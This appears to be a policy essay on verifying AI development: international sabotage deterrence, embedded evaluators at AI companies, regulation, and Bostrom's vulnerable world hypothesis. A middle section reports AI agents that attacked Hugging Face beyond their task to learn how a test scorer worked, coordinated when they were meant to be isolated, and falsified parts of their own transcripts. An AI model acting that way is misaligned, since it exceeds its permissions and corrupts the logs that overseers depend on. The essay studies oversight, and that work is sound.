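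Making AI infrastructure more resilient would reduce the reward for a surprise attack, but some ways of doing this would make verification harder. Mazarr's suggestions include hiding and dispersing parts of the infrastructure, but his plan also calls for the best possible knowledge of China's programmes. If China followed the same advice, American inspectors would have more sites to find and more reason to suspect that they had missed one. Backup power and better cyber defences would interfere less with verification, since they protect a data centre without concealing it.

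### Can threats lead to an agreement?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage could lead to verification, because states won't hurry to install monitoring equipment without a strong reason, and the fear of attack may give them one. Once both sides can detect and stop violations, they could enforce a limit that neither would accept on trust.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and the option of striking first make the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes dangers that both sides share, such as misuse or AI systems that don't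 do what their makers intended. This gives only limited support to Hendrycks and Khoja, because in Root's model the shared dangers change the states' incentives, not their ability to sabotage each other.

The other paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that monitoring can deter a secret advance even when detection is far from certain. In its example, a 32 per cent chance of detection is just enough to make cheating no more attractive than cooperation. The detection rate needed depends on how long the cheat takes to get a useful head start. If that takes six months, monitors need an average of about 0.06 discoveries a month, but if it takes one month, they need about 0.39.

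A cheat who went ahead at the 32 per cent level would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. That risk might be acceptable if both governments weigh the risks calmly, but the deterrent would give little protection against a desperate or reckless one. It would also weaken if monitors often accused states that had kept their promise.

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure its rivals instead of threatening them, for example by publicly promising not to use AI against other countries' survival. They think this would be hard if everyone knew the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but more feasible while rivals were still uncertain. Detailed monitoring of American capabilities could therefore weaken the reassurance it was meant to support.

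Talk of sabotage has moved closer to official policy. In a 2026 report, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, proposed that Washington prepare in case China is first to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human reasoning. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, his options include infiltration, cyberattacks and, most dangerous of all, bombing data centres. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* adds that Stokes wants agencies to work out what intelligence would justify such steps.

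*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The piece doesn't show what China's leaders would do, but Stokes's report could plausibly make them warier of American inspectors. The threat to data centres is real, since Iran hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

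### Attacks on inspected nuclear sites

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. States have attacked several nuclear sites that were open to IAEA inspectors, and these cases provide some evidence on whether inspections protect a site or make it easier to attack.

Inspections don't guarantee that a nuclear site is safe from attack. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, although the IAEA was inspecting it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites under IAEA inspection, including Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow. But secrecy didn't protect Syria's undeclared reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. The IAEA also inspects hundreds of other facilities that nobody has attacked. Governments attack the programmes they fear most, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of inspections on the risk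 of attack.

Inspectors don't seem to have led the attackers to these places. France had openly agreed to build Osirak. An Iranian opposition group revealed Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed Fordow in 2009. Inspections may have affected the timing of the attacks. The IAEA's published figures for Iran's enriched uranium let outsiders estimate how soon the country could make a bomb. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The timing doesn't prove that the vote caused the attack, which must have taken much longer than a day to prepare.

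Published inspection data can also show whether sabotage worked. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Outside analysts used the IAEA's centrifuge counts to estimate how many Iran had lost. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

Claims that attackers used confidential inspection data are harder to assess. Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel, but no public evidence establishes that such information guided the 2025 strikes. Scott Ritter, a former UN inspector, alleged that the United States used information from inspections to choose targets in Iraq in 1998. The CIA had infiltrated those inspection teams, which makes his allegation plausible but does not prove it.

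The aftermath of the attacks is better documented. Iraq moved its weapons work into secret programmes after 1981. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the agency could no longer confirm where the country's most highly enriched uranium was. An attack on a monitored AI project might likewise delay the work but make whatever replaced it harder for everyone to see.

India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, including in years when they were fighting. Both can also retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the agreement isn't their only protection. The United States and China could exchange similar lists of data centres without revealing much, because satellites already show most of the largest ones. The lists would be more sensitive if they also said what each site was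 for.

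## Monitoring AI companies from inside their own country

A list of data centres reveals little about the work inside them, and neither the United States nor China is close to letting the other's inspectors in. But Congress could send inspectors into every large American AI laboratory without China's agreement. Companies can also admit outsiders voluntarily, and Anthropic and OpenAI began to do so more widely in autumn 2026.

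### Reports, audits, inspections and embedded evaluators

The main forms of domestic monitoring differ in who gathers the evidence. Under a reporting duty, the company gathers it. It might have to publish its safety tests or notify a regulator of a serious incident within a set number of days, and readers mostly have to take its word. An outside auditor uses company records to check a specific claim, such as the company's claim that it ran every test its safety policy requires. A state inspector can demand documents, interviews or entry, with a penalty for refusal.

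An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's and can follow up on anything that looks odd. The evaluator could learn things that a chip count or a network tap would not reveal, such as that managers had overruled their own safety team.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier developer permanently admit such evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during and after training. Amodei wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and he sees embedded evaluators as the way to verify promises about pace. He says they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

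Anthropic committed to letting in independent evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to the Guardian report in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors have legal authority that evaluators invited in by an AI company lack.

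### What the companies have allowed

In mid-October Anthropic gave this access to six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares the terms, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

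| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, data, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Whom they tell | The public; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | Depends on the evaluator; some findings go mainly to OpenAI |
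| Whether they can stop work | No such power announced | No such power announced |

Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Its other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

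OpenAI divided the work into narrower projects. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

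Zvi thinks the evaluators are credible partners doing useful work, but that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and has discussed further projects with METR and Transluce, so the access may grow.

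Anthropic and OpenAI had at first wanted more control over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, though Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its talks, and OpenAI says it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

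The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a competitor. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from being embedded in two laboratories at once. This is the same trade-off between transparency and security that arises between rival states, but here it is between competing companies. The companies' concern is reasonable, because METR now has access at both of them. METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

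Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how hard it is to protect secrets without hiding bad news. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not how serious it was.

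### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI then let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

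OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. The transcripts included the agents' unedited chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back after they asked how it had put the data together, and again after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. On the third visit they learned that a word they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name, a mistake they might have published after a shorter visit.

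Their report gave the public an account of the attack from people OpenAI did not employ or pay. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment and took part anyway.

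The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a problem for any monitoring that relies on logs, because the system under investigation may have edited them.

The three people on site had more evidence than they could read. To cover every transcript in their six days there, each would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day. So they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used small samples for some questions. In one random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received instructions that originated with one coordinating agent. If the sample was representative, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

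OpenAI also set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR therefore could not establish whether training had encouraged the behaviour or whether OpenAI's plans would work. METR considers both questions part of a full investigation, which it thinks could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR did not see OpenAI's report on the attack before publication or check the claims in it.

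OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It let METR print only 30 of the more than 100 unedited passages of the agents' reasoning in METR's private report, though METR could paraphrase others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

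A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested legally requiring companies to grant both after severe incidents.

### What outside access has changed

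Outsiders used to rely on informal arrangements for access to AI companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that METR had tried out evaluations with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal commitments from them. By May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence for a report on the risk that AI agents might harm the companies that run them. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

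The clearest practical benefit so far is better security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's own testing had missed an attack that worked about half the time, and the company says the collaboration led to fixes. METR has since spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and three weeks testing OpenAI's, and found new weaknesses in both.

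Outsiders have also publicly disagreed with a company's view of its own risks. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people tend to judge such things badly. METR also thought the section failed to account for the chance that AI could speed up research considerably before it could automate all of it. These gaps would have been harder to find from Anthropic's report alone.

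None of these cases shows a company delaying a release or stopping a training run because an evaluator objected. The reports are also slow. METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack 44 days after the period it covered, and its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November. That is soon enough to improve the next safety policy, but far too late for a competitor that wanted to know whether Anthropic had slowed down this month. Embedded evaluators could in principle report much sooner.

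### Binding and voluntary powers

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and proposed that legislation require them. His outline also includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and a slower pace of frontier development. According to Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei treats these measures as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules.

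Existing rules require much less of American companies:

| Rules | What the authorities can do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Demand documents, evaluate a model, request access to its source code, ask for its withdrawal, impose fines | Duties began in August 2025; under the Act's timetable, enforcement powers followed in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Require published safety plans and incident reports; sue for penalties | In force since January 2026 |
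| New York's RAISE Act | Require safety plans and incident reports; seek penalties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Encourage companies to use outside evaluators | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Require security assessments and details of training data and algorithms; suspend services | In force since August 2023 |

The EU has the strongest of these powers over catastrophic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU's AI Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear what the Commission could do about a model used only inside an American laboratory.

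Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation and does not require an independent audit. Anthropic backed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, a transparency bill in Illinois, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He wanted mandatory tests by outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

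The White House accord only encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four agreements. However, a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

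American authorities can also use more general powers. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to produce evidence that invited evaluators cannot demand. But courts act after the harm has happened, and a case may take years.

China's regulators can inspect a provider and require it to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. The rules apply to services for the public, not to research that stays inside a laboratory, and much of their purpose is political control of content. They also give foreigners very little assurance. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, Shakeel Hashim noted in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that the model's documentation mentioned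 no safety testing before release. DeepSeek might have done the tests and kept the results private. American readers had no way to find out, although a Chinese official could have asked the company.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies

Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of companies that choose them, control their access and may pay them. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it does accept free use of the companies' models, including about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without free use of the models, but it could not do its assessments without access from the companies.

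Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic chose Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should be embedded in a company with which they have other significant business.

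METR's experience is some evidence that evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a company. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months after METR had publicly rejected part of the company's risk report. But this is only one company, at a time when it wanted to be seen as open. A law would protect evaluators better if it guaranteed their access, had a public body assign them, and paid them through a levy on all developers. Companies could then no longer choose a more lenient evaluator.

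Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make embedded evaluators less useful even with the same formal access.

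It is also unclear whether there are enough evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss whatever they don't have time to read. METR's difficulty with 1,300 transcripts supports his view. A small team can still find serious problems, but its failure to find any is weak evidence that none exist.

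### Who gains from the rules

Regulatory capture happens when regulated firms gain enough influence to turn the rules to their own advantage. It is natural to suspect this when Anthropic's chief executive proposes laws that would require competitors to do what Anthropic already does. Fixed compliance costs would give larger companies a further advantage. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million but only 0.01 per cent at one that earns $50 billion.

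SB 53 and RAISE partly address this by applying their heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that this spares them the extra costs. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could also build a very capable model and escape those duties. Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger than training compute.

In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha responds to the charge of self-interest by saying that Amodei was already arguing for rules when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This makes it less likely that he adopted the position to protect a lead, but the rules could still protect one, whatever his motives.

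Monitoring could also give the government too much power over AI companies. An agency that can block dangerous models could also hold up the products of a company that had angered the president, or demand changes for political reasons. Its inspectors would learn which methods work best, and that knowledge would help a government that wanted to take over the technology. Evaluators who can inspect and publish their findings pose less of this danger because they can't stop work, but this also means they offer weaker protection. A law could reduce the risk by limiting the agency to a short list of severe harms, requiring it to publish the reasons for its decisions, and letting companies appeal to a court. These safeguards would work only while the courts were independent and the government obeyed their rulings.

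### Restraint at home and rivals abroad

American companies often argue that domestic rules would help China. Hashim feared that DeepSeek's silence about safety tests would strengthen this argument, because an American company may see little point in holding back its own dangerous models if others will exist anyway. Amodei's answer is to slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and to protect that lead with export controls and better security against theft.

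The strength of the objection depends on the rule. Reporting an incident takes a few employees some hours and barely affects the race. A limit on the pace of AI development could delay progress by months, which would help a rival not bound by it. Publication also has effects abroad that domestic regulators may not intend. The Chinese government can read METR's reports, which could reassure or alarm it. A confidential report to a regulator avoids the alarm but gives China no reassurance.

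In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues try to find measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. They wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. Each recommendation must target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or useful even if AI never automates its own research. It must also not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator likely to be misused.

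Fist and colleagues argue that companies should voluntarily publish more about the science of AI, except for some recent breakthroughs, and about how far they have automated their research. They think this would do little to help China, because leading companies in both countries probably know most of the general science already. They would have the law require disclosure only about how companies manage risk, including incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

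Two bills before Congress include parts of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover internal models, including any that showed, without prompting, an ability to substantially speed up AI research. The government could learn from such reports that a model has the capability Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to watch for, without rivals getting the same information.

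Fist and colleagues also want the government to speed up work on verification tools for agreements between parties that don't trust each other. This meets their own conditions fairly well, because paying engineers to test a network tap doesn't commit anyone to a treaty. But they also recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, and Beijing could see that as an attempt to win the AI race.

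## Safety by surveillance and safety by defence compared

Inspectors at data centres and evaluators inside laboratories watch a few organisations, not the public. That may be enough while only those organisations can build dangerous systems. If small groups could one day use AI to kill millions of people, a society would also need to watch people closely enough to stop attackers while they were still preparing, or protect itself so well that most attacks would fail.

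In a surveillance-favouring scenario, attack stays cheaper than protection, so safety depends on detecting dangerous work in time. If protection instead outpaces attack, as in a defence-favouring scenario, safety does not depend on watching everyone. Biology and engineering limit what protection can do, so nobody can simply choose between the two scenarios, but what governments and companies fund now affects which one happens.

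### From watching data centres to watching people

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, says in *d/acc* that anything a supercomputer can do will probably run on a laptop about five years later. He means this as a rule of thumb, but it roughly fits estimates of how quickly the compute needed for training is falling. If it fell fivefold a year, a run that now takes 3,200 H100 chips would need only about one after five years, though a laptop would still be a good deal slower than that chip.

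As the hardware shrinks, a monitor that wants to cover the same danger has to watch more people and see more of what they do:

| What a dangerous project needs | Whom the monitor watches | What the monitor has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of chips | A small number of companies and states | Large data centres and chip sales |
| Tens of chips | Universities, small firms, cloud customers | Many small sites and rental records |
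| One computer | Anyone who owns one | Programs on private machines |
| A model that anyone can download | Anyone who might misuse it | What people ask, buy and build |

Monitoring can expand from one row of this table to the next even if nobody wants a police state. At each step, officials can argue that the existing system no longer covers the danger, and they already have staff and legal powers to build on. In the last row, counting chips is useless and the monitor has to judge what people intend.

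The slide isn't inevitable, because an attacker may need more than a model. Someone who wants to make a virus, for example, also needs DNA. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA as a service, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that does it. Large developers will probably also have more powerful systems than any that can run on a laptop, and could use them to improve protection.

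### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom asks what would happen if an attacker needed nothing that regulators could easily control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, a ban on nuclear research would have failed, because physicists elsewhere would have rediscovered the method. No government could have collected all the glass and batteries either. Sooner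 or later, some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
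- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 per cent that lasts over ten years. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half of that 15 per cent share.

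He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful actors gain by causing mass destruction | Global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
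| 0 | "Surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment destroys the planet | A technology has a hidden risk that its users miss | More caution beforehand |

A race to superintelligence resembles Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. He describes a leading developer who must launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. Watching citizens wouldn't solve this problem. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse, although it might make arms treaties easier to verify. Someone can therefore support data centre inspections to address the race between states and still oppose surveillance of the public as a response to "easy nukes".

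Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### The case for preventive policing

Stopping all technological progress would be a disaster in its own right, according to Bostrom, and changing people's motives would help less than it seems. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilisation only if enough people used it, and that the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If a campaign halves the number of people willing to use the weapon, it helps only when the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, and there are four such ranges, so the chance of devastation falls by only

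0.3 / 4 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

This leaves policing that stops attackers before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer, send a drone or order an arrest. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, or about $1.1 trillion for 8 billion people, which is less than 1 per cent of world output. It might even save money by preventing ordinary crime.

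Such a system would take many years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning of a dangerous discovery. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

The system would also have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. That is at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose the software flags 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

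| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 7,920 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 8 million | 7,992 million |

Officers would have about 1,000 false alarms for each real attacker. Cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 80 would prevent most of the destruction if each could destroy one city, but it would achieve almost nothing if a single attacker could release a virus that killed billions. If 5 per cent of the world's people lived in countries that refused to take part, the surveillance would miss about 400 attackers. Bostrom accepts that one unwilling country could be intolerable in such a world and that others might have to force it to join.

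In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to something like easy nukes, and he warned against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right about the trend, the public would bear the burdens of surveillance without facing the danger that was supposed to justify it.

### How surveillance could become permanent

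Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as permanent repressive rule, that later generations cannot undo. Repressive governments have ended when people rebelled, officials changed sides, rulers died or foreign armies defeated them. A government that can hear every conversation could arrest the organisers of a rebellion before it began. If software did most of the watching, the government would also depend on fewer officials who might change sides. If it were a world government, there would be no foreign armies to defeat it.

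Bostrom acknowledges much of this. He warns that a world government controlled by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Milder surveillance could also do harm, since people who think everything they say is recorded may avoid unusual opinions and ways of life.

Bostrom hopes that careful design could reduce the danger of misuse. Several independent organisations might have to agree before the surveillance system could run, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. But a government powerful enough to arrest the heads of those organisations could probably get their agreement. Bostrom sees no fundamental technical barrier to building a system that resists misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to succeed.

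His best reply is that a government that starts surveillance in a calm period can debate the rules and build in safeguards, while one that starts after losing a city may accept whatever the security services propose. A cautious system built early could therefore lower the chance of totalitarian rule if it prevented a more brutal system later.

### Surveillance that reveals less

In a talk at an Effective Altruism conference, Ben Garfinkel (2018) questioned whether more security has to mean less privacy. A police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a perfectly accurate sniffer dog, the officer would learn only whether there was a bomb. The owner could also see that the police had used a dog and hear whether it barked, so the officer couldn't easily lie about the result.

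Software can sometimes do the same. Suppose one person has robbed three banks and the police want to know who made calls near all of them. Traditionally, they would collect the records of three phone masts, which might cover tens of thousands of people, and look for a number that appears in all three. Garfinkel describes a 2014 method that finds the match without revealing the other records, so the police might learn only one or two names. He also believed that Estonia had used a related method to detect tax fraud without seeing companies' private accounts.

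These methods rely on secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. The simplest version adds numbers. Suppose three AI companies have used 50, 20 and 30 units of compute and want to reveal only the total. Each splits its figure into three random pieces, keeps one and gives one to each of the others:

| | Piece that A holds | Piece that B holds | Piece that C holds |
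|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 50 | 12 | 31 | 7 |
| B's figure, 20 | 9 | −4 | 15 |
| C's figure, 30 | −6 | 22 | 14 |
| Sum that each publishes | 15 | 49 | 36 |

The published sums add up to 100, but no company can work out another's figure unless two of them share their pieces. A treaty office could use the total to check a joint limit. The method doesn't prevent a company from entering a false figure, so inspectors would still have to confirm that each one entered its true figure.

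Garfinkel also wants the public to be able to check the agencies that conduct surveillance. An agency could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it follows an approved procedure without publishing details that would help criminals evade it. He points out that similar tools could help states verify arms agreements without exposing their secrets, which is close to what Daley means by filterability.

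These tools limit what a search reveals about innocent people, but not what a government searches for. Software that finds the one person who was near three banks can also find everyone who attended three protests. People who can't change the rules have little reason to be reassured by proof that officials are following them. The sniffer dog also has to be accurate to protect privacy. At the error rates above, officers would still have a reason to investigate 8 million innocent people.

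### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's alternative to central control is d/acc, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means developing protective technology faster than technology that helps attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He includes technology that protects against physical attacks, diseases, hacking and misinformation.

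When protection is easy, people have less need for a powerful ruler to keep them safe. Buterin expects that if it is hard, conflict will continue until the strongest side takes control. He also thinks the danger often comes from central authorities themselves. He considers militaries the most likely to build a superintelligence that causes a disaster, and governments tend to exempt their militaries from safety rules. A surveillance system with the same exemption would not cover the developers he worries about most.

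His example is a pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the new virus, and people wear masks or stay at home when a device warns them. Only about 60 per cent follow this advice, but it is enough to end the outbreak. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect six others and that filters cut this to two. If 60 per cent of infected people then pass the virus to nobody, the average falls to

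2 × 0.4 = 0.8

Each round of infections is now smaller than the last, and after ten rounds there are only about a tenth as many new cases. Protection like this still works when many people ignore it, whereas surveillance against an attack that one person could carry out fails if it misses that person.

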